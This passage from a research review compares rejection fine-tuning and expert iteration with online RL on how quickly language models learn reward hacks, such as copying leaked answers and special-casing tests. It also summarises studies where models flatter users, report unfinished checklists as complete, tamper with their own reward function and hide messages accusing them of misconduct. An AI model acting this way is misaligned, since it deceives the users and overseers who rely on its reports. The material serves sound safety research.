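| RL left to run | 67.9 (+25.9) | 5.7 (−24.8) | 81.9 (+32.4) | 16.2 (−3.4) |
| Fine-tuning on random passes | 45.8 (+3.8) | 32.0 (+1.5) | 54.6 (+5.1) | 15.9 (−3.7) |
| Fine-tuning on passes screened by TRACE | 47.1 (+5.1) | 35.0 (+4.5) | 67.2 (+17.7) | 15.4 (−4.2) |
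| Fine-tuning on passes screened by gradient fingerprint | 45.7 (+3.7) | 37.1 (+6.6) | 32.8 (−16.7) | 23.3 (+3.7) |

In both tasks, continued RL raised loophole accuracy more than six times as much as fine-tuning on random passes did. In maths, continued RL also removed most of the model's true accuracy, while fine-tuning barely changed it. The leak caused this loss, since a separate model that Wang and colleagues trained with RL on prompts without leaks reached a true accuracy of 48.4 per cent in maths and 36.5 per cent in code.

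In code, true accuracy fell by ten problems out of 271 under fine-tuning and by nine under RL. If we treat the test problems as independent draws, the difference between two rows has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so neither drop is clearly distinguishable from noise. The same is true of fine-tuning's gains in loophole accuracy, which are only slightly larger than one standard error. RL's gains are about eight standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each row reports a single figure with no spread across repeated training runs.

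### Estimating the hack rate

Loophole accuracy includes problems that the model solved honestly, so it is not a hack rate, but the two columns for each task can be used to estimate one. A response counts towards true accuracy only if it is correct whichever answer is planted, so subtracting true accuracy from loophole accuracy leaves the problems that the model gets right only when the leak is right. Dividing that difference by loophole accuracy gives the accepted hack share.

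| Training after the checkpoint | Maths, hack rate | Maths, accepted hack share | Code, hack rate | Code, accepted hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 11.5% | 27% | 29.9% | 60% |
| RL left to run | 62.2% | 92% | 65.7% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on random passes | 13.8% | 30% | 38.7% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on passes screened by TRACE | 12.1% | 26% | 51.8% | 77% |
| Fine-tuning on passes screened by gradient fingerprint | 8.6% | 19% | 9.5% | 29% |

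These estimates agree with the hacking curves that Wang and colleagues plotted during training, which reach 92 per cent in maths and 81 per cent in code. They may still be somewhat high, because the test also counts it as hacking when a model can solve a problem but abandons the right answer after seeing a wrong hint. That can't explain the whole collapse, because a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on the same maths leak also failed when Wang, Joshi and colleagues removed the hint altogether.

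RL still raised the estimated hack rate far more than fine-tuning did, by 51 points in maths and 36 in code, compared with 2 and 9. The difference was smaller for the accepted hack share in code, which rose from 60 to 71 per cent under one round of fine-tuning and to 80 per cent under RL, so fine-tuning produced about half the increase that RL did. Loophole accuracy doesn't show this because fine-tuning replaced some honest passes with hacks without adding many passes overall.

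The maths result does not match the simplest softmax model, in which online RL reduces the share of whichever kind of pass is rarer. Hacks were the rarer kind at the checkpoint, at 27 per cent of passes, yet RL multiplied their odds about 29-fold. Pooling easy and hard problems can't account for this alone, because the model stopped giving correct answers to most of the problems it had been solving honestly. The result fits better with a model that learns to copy, a strategy that works on every prompt and passes more reliably than arithmetic. Fine-tuning on random passes raised the odds of a hack among passes by a factor of only 1.14 in maths, close to the factor of 1 that an exact-fit filter would give, and by a factor of 1.6 in code.

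### Why the comparison isn't a fair race

Wang and colleagues don't report their rollout budgets, including how many responses they sampled per prompt for fine-tuning and how long the RL baseline ran. They also don't say which RL algorithm they used in maths and code. Their appendix gives RL settings only for a separate multiple-choice task, where they used GRPO.

In the earlier study, Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained mainly with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an online method that compares each rollout with the average of the others for the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In maths they used batches of 1,024 and five rollouts per prompt, which makes 5,120 rollouts per step if the batch size counts prompts. If the later study kept those settings, its RL baseline may have run for only ten steps beyond the checkpoint, or 51,200 rollouts, because the study's maths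 hacking curve reaches 92 per cent at step 20, the same as the estimate for that baseline. The training set has 24,379 maths problems, so sampling three responses to each for fine-tuning would already have used more rollouts than that. It isn't clear from the published details whether RL moved further on fewer rollouts or had a much larger budget.

The amount of training differs too. In both tasks, fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 128 in maths and 64 in code. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and three batch sizes but don't say whether they chose among them by true accuracy, which would have favoured settings that led to less hacking. They also don't report KL divergence from the checkpoint for either method. Loophole accuracy hardly changed under fine-tuning, which suggests that the model as a whole changed much less than under reinforcement learning.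 A comparison at equal divergence might look different.

The experiment used only one round of fine-tuning, so it didn't test expert iteration. In code, if a second round had again multiplied the odds of a hack by 1.6, the accepted hack share would have reached about 80 per cent, where RL ended up. In maths, at 1.14 per round, matching RL would have taken about 25 rounds. These projections rest on noisy factors from a single run, and hacking would grow more slowly if the model also learned to solve more problems honestly.

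The model had also learned the hack through RL before the comparison began. At the checkpoint, it was already copying the answer on about one in nine maths test problems and three in ten code test problems, and copies made up most of the passing code answers. Fine-tuning therefore had plenty of hacks to imitate. The experiment measures how much each method amplifies an established hack. It provides no evidence about which method would pick up a rare hack sooner when starting from an untrained model.

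### When the filter also screens for hacks

The two screened arms and the random arm use the same starting checkpoint and fine-tuning settings, and differ only in how passing samples are selected. Comparing them is a cleaner test of one part of the theory, that what filtered self-imitation teaches depends on the mix of samples kept.

TRACE, the detector from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cuts the model's reasoning off at various points and forces an answer. If the model can give the rewarded answer early on, it probably didn't need the reasoning. The gradient fingerprint records how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. Wang and colleagues compute these changes for small add-on matrices in five layers, compress them to 1,024 numbers and sort the responses into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 responses near the centre of each cluster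 and judges which cluster contains the hacks.

In maths, 88 per cent of the responses kept by the fingerprint passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71 per cent of those kept by TRACE, so hacks made up about 12 per cent of the fingerprint's training set and 29 per cent of TRACE's. The model trained on the set with fewer hacks also had the lower estimated hack rate, at 8.6 per cent compared with 12.1. True accuracy was five points higher with the fingerprint than with random selection, but loophole accuracy was nearly the same (45.7 and 45.8 per cent) and would not have revealed the benefit of screening.

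The effect in code was much larger. Fingerprint screening cut the estimated hack rate from 29.9 per cent at the checkpoint to 9.5, while random selection raised it to 38.7. The TRACE arm, which used a weak screen, hacked more than the random arm. Wang and colleagues don't report how many hacks each screen let through in code, so it's unclear whether TRACE's set contained more hacks than a random draw.

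This doesn't make filtered self-imitation inherently safer than online RL. The fingerprint adds outside judgement about which responses are hacks, and Wang and colleagues didn't give an RL arm the same judgement, for instance by withholding the reward from flagged rollouts. The result does show that a developer can reverse the growth of hacking in a single round by changing which passing samples the model imitates.

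### The multiple-choice task

The third task used logic puzzles from a law school admission test. It had no planted leak, but a model can earn the reward by guessing. Wang and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for one epoch on 1,000 questions, using 32 questions per batch and eight rollouts per question. That comes to about 31 steps and 8,000 rollouts. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01.

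Test accuracy was 45.6 per cent at the starting checkpoint. It fell to 44.3 with continued RL. Fine-tuning raised it to 48.3 with randomly selected passes, 50.4 with TRACE screening and 53.5 with fingerprint screening. The test has only 230 questions, so the drop under RL is three questions and the gain from random selection is six, both well within sampling error.

The task also provides little evidence about hacking. GPT-5 judged each response's reasoning, and Wang and colleagues labelled a correct answer with unsound reasoning as a hack. That label includes lucky guesses and honest mistakes that cancelled out. They report only test accuracy for the final models, so hack rates can't be compared across methods.

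### Near misses

A non-exhaustive search found no second study that runs rejection fine-tuning or expert iteration alongside PPO, GRPO or RLOO on the same exploitable programmatic verifier, though one may exist. A few projects come close to this design.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used RL and supervised fine-tuning on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under RL, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. After fine-tuning, the tendency to hack spread to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. But the fine-tuning data consisted of chosen exploit examples instead of all outputs that passed a filter, so the results can't show how much hacking a model would learn from filtered outputs. They do suggest that a comparison on one model family may not hold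 for another.

The choice of RL algorithm also affects reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three online methods, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, under exploitable rewards. At 2 billion parameters, GRPO was far more robust than the other two. At 8 billion, GRPO and DAPO were similar and RLOO was clearly worse. If the RL baseline in the gradient-fingerprint study did use RLOO, GRPO might have produced a smaller gap.

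### The experiment that would fill the gap

Countdown-Code would suit a direct comparison of filtered self-imitation and online RL because researchers could count hacks exactly and distinguish edited tests from edited problems and lucky passes. Both methods would start from the same model, with no RL beforehand.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows how to make sure the starting model hacks occasionally. Before running GRPO against language-model judges, it briefly fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with each hack pattern seeded into 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. Using the same three rates would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on how rare the hack is at the start.

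Four arms, each with 61,440 rollouts, would separate the main explanations.

| Arm | Fresh samples | Training on each batch | Failures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 240 batches of 256 | One update | Yes |
| Expert iteration, very short rounds | 240 batches of 256 | One update | No |
| Expert iteration, long rounds | 6 batches of 10,240 | Four epochs | No |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 1 batch of 61,440 | Four epochs | No |

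GRPO and the short-round arm would differ only in how they treat failures and, as a result, in how much weight they give to easy prompts. Comparing short rounds with long ones would show the effect of training repeatedly on older samples. Comparing six rounds with one would isolate the effect of sampling again from a model that has already learned some hacking. If the odds that a passing sample was a hack grew by a steady factor in each long round, the model would be learning a strategy, whereas flat odds would mean it was memorising solutions.

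Each arm also needs a control run with the test file locked. This would show how much the method improves legitimate task performance when hacking is impossible. Learning rates could also be tuned in this setting without favoring values that encourage or discourage hacking. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs. In his comparison without a loophole, Chaudhry gave rejection fine-tuning a 27-run sweep and GRPO a single recipe, which guards against a weak baseline but tunes the two methods unequally.

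Repeated runs would use most of the compute. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 RL runs on coding problems with loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts are hacks. Onset varied so much between runs of the same recipe that the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24 per cent on average. Five runs per arm would therefore be too few to detect a modest difference in onset. Ten runs of each arm, with and without the loophole, would make 80 runs for each starting dose. The 325 runs averaged about 59,000 rollouts each and took about 9,000 hours on A100 chips, or 28 hours per run, so 80 runs of similar size would take roughly 2,200 hours.

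Researchers would compare the methods at matched numbers of rollouts, recording the pass rate, hack rate and accepted hack share on unseen puzzles, along with KL divergence from the starting model. They would report the onset of hacking in rollouts, at thresholds of 5 and 50 per cent, since one method might start hacking earlier and the other might reach 50 per cent sooner. They should also test the final models with the test file locked, to find out whether a model that hacks has lost the ability to solve the puzzles or has just stopped using it.

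A pilot would take much less computing on the digit-replacement task from Moya and colleagues, even with a filtered arm added, because almost every response copied the hint after only 320 GRPO rollouts. The starting mixture should contain fewer copied hints than correct solutions, so that the simplest softmax account predicts a fall in the hack share under RL while the strategy account predicts a rise.

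## Learning speed and sample reuse when the verifier is sound

Researchers have compared the two methods more often on tasks with a sound verifier, where an output passes only if its answer is correct, than on tasks with a flawed one. These experiments can't measure hacking, but they measure how quickly each method turns a model's occasional behavior into a reliable one. Since both methods reinforce hacks that pass just as they reinforce correct answers, that speed should also affect how quickly a rare hack becomes common. Estimates of the gap between the two methods vary across studies.

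### GRPO's lead on counting problems

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on problems that each have one integer answer. In one test problem, the model must take the integers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them, find each remainder after division by 7, subtract 9 from each remainder and give the most common result, which is −9. The verifier compares the model's answer with the one a program computed.

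He graded the problems by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts. Easy problems had at least six successes and hard ones at most one. He then built three training sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the model had solved between one and seven times. These are the prompts most likely to give GRPO a training signal.

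Rejection fine-tuning used 192 samples per prompt from the untrained model, keeping only those that passed and removing duplicates. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The table shows accuracy on 300 unseen problems, averaged over three training runs per arm. Greedy accuracy comes from always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy is the average over eight random attempts.

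| Training | Times sampled | Passes over the data | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, easy prompts | 1 | 8 | 65.9% | 53.5% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 300 | 1 | 74.3% | 70.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, mixed prompts | 1 | 4 | 69.6% | 54.4% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 300 | 1 | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, curated prompts | 1 | 4 | 66.9% | 51.2% |
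| Expert iteration, curated prompts | 3 | 4 per round | 70.1% | 58.5% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 300 | 1 | 77.8% | 76.3% |

GRPO's lead in greedy accuracy was 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed and 10.9 on the curated. Rejection fine-tuning barely changed greedy accuracy. It raised sampled accuracy, but better formatting may account for that. When Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, sampled accuracy rose even further, to 60.3 per cent.

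He registered his hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before training began. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation between runs and had the same sign on a set of harder problems. All three of GRPO's leads met this test, but only the curated comparison was in the original plan. In that comparison, GRPO had 19,200 rollouts and fine-tuning had 14,016. He added the two comparisons with equal rollouts after seeing the test results. GRPO's lead was similar in those, so the extra rollouts probably don't explain it.

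GRPO's models also wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as failures. Even if every cut-off fine-tuning answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the harder problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 per cent of GRPO's answers, so those results are weak evidence of the size of its lead there.

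### What differs between the arms

GRPO drew new samples 300 times, trained on each sample once and learned from failures. Rejection fine-tuning sampled once, discarded the failures and made four or eight passes over the rest. The expert iteration arm tested part of this difference by running three rounds on the curated prompts, with 64 samples per prompt in each round. Every round continued from the latest weights.

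Those refreshes recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points in greedy accuracy and 7.3 of the 25.1 points in sampled accuracy, about 30 per cent of each. Fresher samples may not explain all of the gain, because expert iteration also trained on 7,828 kept samples instead of 6,653 and took more optimiser steps. The greedy gain is also only 0.9 points larger than the 2.3 points by which accuracy could change when Chaudhry tested the same model on another machine.

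The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of learning from failures, sampling 300 times instead of three, and having more rollouts. GRPO's learning rate was also five times the rate selected for fine-tuning on the curated prompts. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because GRPO still led on the easy and mixed prompts, where both methods used the same rate.

The filter also left hard prompts underrepresented in the training set. They made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples, or 7.5 per cent. Five prompts had no correct sample. GRPO drew eight rollouts whenever a prompt came up and, as the earlier prompt-mix calculation showed, gives extra weight to a rare pass on a hard prompt. Its training signal also came from fewer prompts as training went on, because the share of groups with identical rewards on the mixed prompts rose from 26–29 per cent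 in the first 25 steps to 61–70 per cent in the last 25.

After GRPO training on mixed prompts, hard test problems accounted for 85 per cent of the gain over the untrained model, compared with 76 per cent after training on curated prompts. The untrained model solved 29 of the 100 hard test problems. After GRPO on mixed prompts it solved 58, while the models trained by rejection fine-tuning solved between 23 and 30.

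A shortage of hard examples after filtering doesn't seem to fully explain GRPO's lead over fine-tuning. When both methods trained only on easy prompts, GRPO still solved about 41 of the hard test problems and led fine-tuning by 8.4 points overall. Chaudhry predicted that curating the prompts would let fine-tuning recover most of GRPO's lead, but accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with fine-tuning on the full mixed set. However, curation still left some prompts with more kept samples than others, and he didn't test a cap on samples per prompt, which would address this imbalance more directly.

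### Studies that found a smaller gap

In earlier work, expert iteration looked at least as good as online RL. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PPO on school maths problems, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each round of expert iteration drew 96 samples per question and retrained the original pretrained model on the distinct correct ones. PPO drew 1,024 rollouts at a time and trained on each batch four times.

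Havrilla and colleagues found that when both methods started from a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, expert iteration reached 48 and 53 per cent on the GSM8K benchmark with the two model sizes, and PPO with a pass/fail reward reached 44 and 51. PPO peaked after about 60,000 rollouts, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. In runs without that fine-tuning, cutting expert iteration's samples per question from 96 to 4 reduced its rollouts to about as many as PPO needed and lowered its final score by a few points. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the methods performed alike because neither explored far beyond what the starting model could already do.

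In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew new samples at every iteration for both kinds of training. Each iteration sampled four responses to each of 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 860,000 maths problems. Their filtered method, RAFT, trained only on the correct responses. A second version, RAFT++, also used clipping and reweighted each token to correct for changes in the model since sampling. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

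| Starting model | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 26.9% |

Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points, while RAFT++ trailed it by only 0.2 and 0.8. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO later overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had dropped sharply. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit on the LLaMA model, entropy held steadier and performance improved later in training. This suggests that training on failures contributes less to early speed than to keeping the model's outputs varied enough for it to go on improving. One hundred iterations took about 410,000 rollouts, more than 20 times the whole GRPO budget in the counting experiment,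 so the crossover point may not apply to smaller runs.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO with pass/fail rewards amounts to a form of filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples. They claim comparable performance for a variant that also makes failed responses less likely, so it is closer to online RL than to filtered self-imitation. They also tested a variant that trained only on passes. All the methods drew five responses per prompt in batches of 64 prompts and made several updates before sampling again. The filtered variants skipped groups in which all responses passed or all failed.

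| Task and model | GRPO | Passes only | Passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 62.0% | 57.3% | 63.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 37.7% | 44.0% | 37.9% |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 71.4% | 53.6% | 65.9% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0% | 56.9% | 54.9% |

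On GSM8K, training only on passes trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points with every model, and adding failures closed much of that gap. On the Countdown puzzles, the ranking changed with the model: training only on passes led by 6 points with the smallest model and trailed by 18 with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Samineni and colleagues report one result for each training condition, so it isn't clear how much of this would hold up in repeated runs.

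### Does refresh frequency explain the disagreement?

The gap tends to shrink as the samples get fresher. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points when the filtered method sampled once, by 7.7 points when it sampled three times, and usually by less than 5 points when it sampled at every iteration. But these studies also used different models, tasks and numbers of prompts. Chaudhry repeated at most 100 prompts throughout training, while Xiong and colleagues had enough prompts to run hundreds of iterations without repeating one. He says his results don't contradict theirs, because he never tested fine-tuning that refreshed its samples at every step. The 18-point gap on Countdown shows that filtered training can fall well behind even with fresh samples.

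Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested GRPO with much less frequent rollout generation. They generated rollouts in four large stages and spread 4,096 updates across them, using different rollouts for each update. Standard GRPO generates new rollouts 1,024 times over the same number of updates, yet the four-stage version matched or beat its average accuracy on maths problems with four of five models.

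Reusing samples in this way required changes to GRPO. With ordinary clipping and 1,024 updates per stage, accuracy levelled off early because clipping removed much of the training signal from older samples. With looser clipping, the model learned well and then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to failed responses that the current model had become very unlikely to produce, and prevented it by excluding those responses from the update.

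For most of these models, modified GRPO lost no accuracy when it refreshed its samples only four times. Expert iteration in the counting experiment refreshed its samples three times and still trailed GRPO by 7.7 points. Refresh frequency therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, unless filtered training depends more on fresh samples than GRPO does.

There is some evidence that reusing samples harms imitation more than PPO. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, but too much reuse hurt best-of-N imitation, which trains on the highest-scoring of several samples. The proposed reason is that imitation keeps pulling the model back towards the older version that generated the samples, while PPO's clipping limits the influence of old samples. The rejection fine-tuning arms in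 the counting experiment made four or eight passes over old samples without clipping, so the same effect may have held them back.

Reusing samples can hurt online RL. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), increasing the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16 lowered the accuracy of GRPO and two related algorithms on Qwen3-8B-Base. *BAPO* (2025) reports that older samples made entropy fall faster under GRPO and made training less stable.

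Reusing samples can still help if developers control it. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) mixed fresh rollouts with stored ones, discarded those that were too old and favoured those with large advantages. This beat ordinary GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3 model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO in maths and code with fewer samples.

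Imitation can also be fast when the samples are good enough. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every rollout from an online RL run and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all, correct or not. The copy made one update per batch, in the original order, and its accuracy stayed within about 1 percentage point of the RL model's on average throughout training. When the copy saw the batches in reverse, its accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as it imitated earlier and earlier rollouts.

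Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base repeatedly on only the last of 1,000 RL batches brought it within a point of the RL model's final performance on three benchmarks. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get that close. Most of RL training therefore seems to go toward producing better samples, which the model can then learn from quickly. But those samples came from online RL, where rewards and failures contributed to every update. Fresh samples help filtered training only if the model improves between draws. In the counting experiment, the first round of fine-tuning barely improved greedy accuracy, which may be why drawing new samples recovered so little of the gap.

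### From rare successes to rare hacks

In the counting experiment, GRPO made the model succeed more often but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98 per cent of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96 per cent. The chance that a single attempt succeeded rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70 and 77 per cent. If a model occasionally finds an exploit by chance, GRPO should make it use the exploit more often too, especially on hard prompts where few honest solutions pass.

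Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contained a hack. A single draw of 19,200 rollouts would contain about 19 hacks. These would make up 0.24 per cent of the fine-tuning data when added to the 7,961 correct samples from the mixed prompts, and a model that fitted the data exactly would hack at that rate. Under GRPO, a hack would appear only about once every 16 steps at first. But if training on those early hacks made hacking more likely, later batches would contain more of them, and the growth could compound over the rest of the 300 steps. This feedback can't occur in one round of fine-tuning, because all the samples are drawn before training starts.

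None of these studies included hacks, which may be easier to learn than arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 7,961 correct solutions hardly improved greedy accuracy on counting problems, but a model might need far fewer examples to learn an exploit that works on every prompt. In that case, GRPO's lead on counting problems would overstate its lead in hacking. GRPO also improved honest problem-solving much more than fine-tuning did, so its accepted samples would include more honest solutions alongside any hacks.

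Chaudhry's reward for any clearly stated answer comes closest to a flawed verifier. In a single run with that reward, GRPO raised the share of samples with a clearly stated answer from 77 to 99 per cent, while greedy accuracy fell from 67.3 to 63.7 per cent. The run is weak evidence about rare behaviour because the untrained model already stated its answer clearly most of the time. Chaudhry also did not test fine-tuning with the same reward.

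Havrilla and colleagues suggest that PPO may resist flawed rewards better than expert iteration, because clipping and a KL penalty keep the model closer to where it started. That protection depends on the settings. For example, the GRPO runs on counting problems had no KL penalty. *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns that training repeatedly on old successes can lock a model into the solutions it already has. If one of those solutions is a hack, repeated training could entrench it.

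The ranking may also depend on how common the hack is at the start. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on passes at first moved the model away from its starting point faster than GRPO did, but then stalled as the model's outputs became less varied. With samples as fresh as theirs, filtered training might amplify an already common hack sooner, while GRPO would be more likely to find a rare one later.

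## Experiments on filtered self-imitation alone

Filtered self-imitation can teach a hack only if the hack appears among the samples, so its effect on a rare hack depends first on how the developer samples. Several studies have run the method without an RL arm, so their results can't show which method leads to more hacking. They test whether better exploration finds more hacks, whether hacking spreads to new tasks, and whether a stricter filter stops it. Most used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

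### A curriculum that only hacks could pass

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model finds more hacks to imitate when it can reflect on its reward. They used five tasks, adapted from Denison and colleagues (2024), that demand progressively more technical skill and willingness to deceive. In all but the first, the model could run commands in a sandbox.

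| Task | What passed | Output-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | Agreeing with the user's stated views, with a grader score of at least 0.9 out of 1 | 100,000 |
| Tool-use flattery | Rating the user's deliberately poor poems at least 3 out of 5 | 500,000 |
| Nudged rubric modification | Reporting an unfinished checklist as complete | 1,500,000 |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | The same, with a different version of the checklist file | 100,000 |
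| Reward tampering | Editing the model's own reward function so that it returns a positive value | Test only |

On each of the first four tasks, they sampled from gpt-4o-mini, fine-tuned it on the samples that passed, and used the new weights for the next task. They stopped the run if a task yielded fewer than ten passing samples. They call this expert iteration, but each task had only one round.

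The experiment had two arms, with three runs of each. In the single-attempt arm, the model tried the task once per rollout. In the reflective arm, it had up to five attempts within one context. After a failed attempt, it saw its reward and a request to reflect on how to do better. The rollout ended at the first pass, and only the passing attempt entered the training set. Both arms had the same output-token budget for each task, 2.2 million in all. The budget excluded input tokens, which reflection uses more of because the context includes earlier attempts.

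### What reflection added to exploration

Before any training, McKee-Reid and colleagues measured how often models passed the insubordinate checklist task. gpt-4o-mini never passed in 10,240 single attempts, but with reflection it passed in 2 per cent of 512 rollouts, or about ten.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. Zero passes in 10,240 attempts implies a true rate below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a rollout would need about 70 independent attempts for a 2 per cent chance of success, and the model had ten at most. The model also saw from the reward that its honest report had scored badly, feedback that a model with one attempt never gets. In one published rollout, a model already trained on the first two tasks admitted that the checklist was incomplete, reflected on the low score and then reported the checklist as complete.

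Stronger models needed less help. In single attempts, gpt-4o passed 0.2 per cent of the time and o1-mini 1.1 per cent. Reflection raised the rate to as much as 97 per cent for models other than gpt-4o-mini. Reward tampering was harder to find, and without fine-tuning, neither gpt-4o-mini nor gpt-4o discovered it through reflection.

### What the models learned from their passes

The number of passing samples in each run shows where reflection paid off. A dash means that the run had already stopped.

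| Task | Single attempts, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Reflection, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 336 / 310 / 282 | 91 / 81 / 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 20 / 10 / 59 | 70 / 56 / 35 |
| Nudged rubric modification | – / – / 19 | 12 / 45 / 5 |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | – / – / 342 | 78 / 144 / – |

On the easiest task, reflection produced about a quarter as many passes as single attempts, because it used tokens on a hack the model already found easily. On the second task, it produced nearly twice as many. Two of the three single-attempt runs then stopped for lack of passes, as did one reflective run.

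The last two rows show how quickly filtered self-imitation can amplify a hack. In the third single-attempt run, the model produced 19 passes on the nudged checklist from 1.5 million tokens, or one for every 79,000. After fine-tuning on those 19, it produced 342 passes on the other checklist from 100,000 tokens, or one for every 292. Assuming each run used its full token budget, passes per token rose about 270-fold in that run, and 97-fold and 48-fold in the two reflective runs that reached this stage. The untrained model had never passed the second checklist in 10,240 attempts, though some of the rise may still come from that checklist being easier.

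The strategy formula from the theory section predicts a jump like this, because honest attempts never passed and the hack had no competition. Each checklist task also used a single prompt. A model that had only memorised its answers would have gained less from a change of checklist.

McKee-Reid and colleagues tested the trained models with 1,024 single attempts on each later task. Reward tampering appeared, very rarely, in two of the three reflective runs and in none of the three single-attempt runs. This is weak evidence that reflection caused it. If two of the six runs would have shown tampering regardless of method, there would be a one in five chance that both were reflective runs. The two groups also received different amounts of training on hacks, since only one single-attempt run completed the curriculum. Reflection may have mattered mainly because it produced enough passing attempts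 to keep the training going.

The design limits what the experiment can show about the mix of hacks and honest work. Only hacks could pass, so they made up 100 per cent of the accepted samples, and each task had only one round, so the experiment couldn't show how that share changes over rounds. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that hacks would probably make up a small fraction of the training set in more realistic settings. They also note that some passes weren't clearly deceptive, because the model sometimes tried to finish the outstanding checklist items after being told in the prompt that it was too late.

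### Fifteen rounds on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Hacking can also spread to tasks that look quite different from the training tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 15 rounds of expert iteration on four multiple-choice datasets. These rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's opinion, confirming a user's factual mistake, giving the answer that a person with incomplete information would believe, and choosing the answer to which a grader had assigned the most points. In each round, the researchers took 100 prompts from each dataset, drew five samples per prompt (2,000 in total), and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring sample for each prompt (400 in total).

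The researchers tested the model on four other datasets. Two offered unethical actions that would win approval or reward. In the third, the model chose between sound code and code that special-cased a faulty test. In the fourth, it worked as an email assistant and could hide a message accusing it of misconduct. The average hack rate across the four rose 2.6-fold, with increases ranging from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the code task.

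The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples to reason in a scratchpad, which the scoring ignored. GPT-4 Turbo judged that, after expert iteration, the model reasoned more often about what the user or grader believed and how they would evaluate the answer. The filter selected completions by their answers alone, but fine-tuning trained the model to imitate whole completions, so any reasoning that tended to precede a rewarded answer also became more common. This may be how hacking generalized to datasets with different rewards.

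A smaller, one-round test separated the effect of the filter from that of fine-tuning itself. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 500 of its own answers that agreed with the user's opinion, and another on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. The first copy hacked more than the second on every dataset except the code and email tasks, which resembled the training questions least. It also scored worse on prompts where the honest answer earned the reward.

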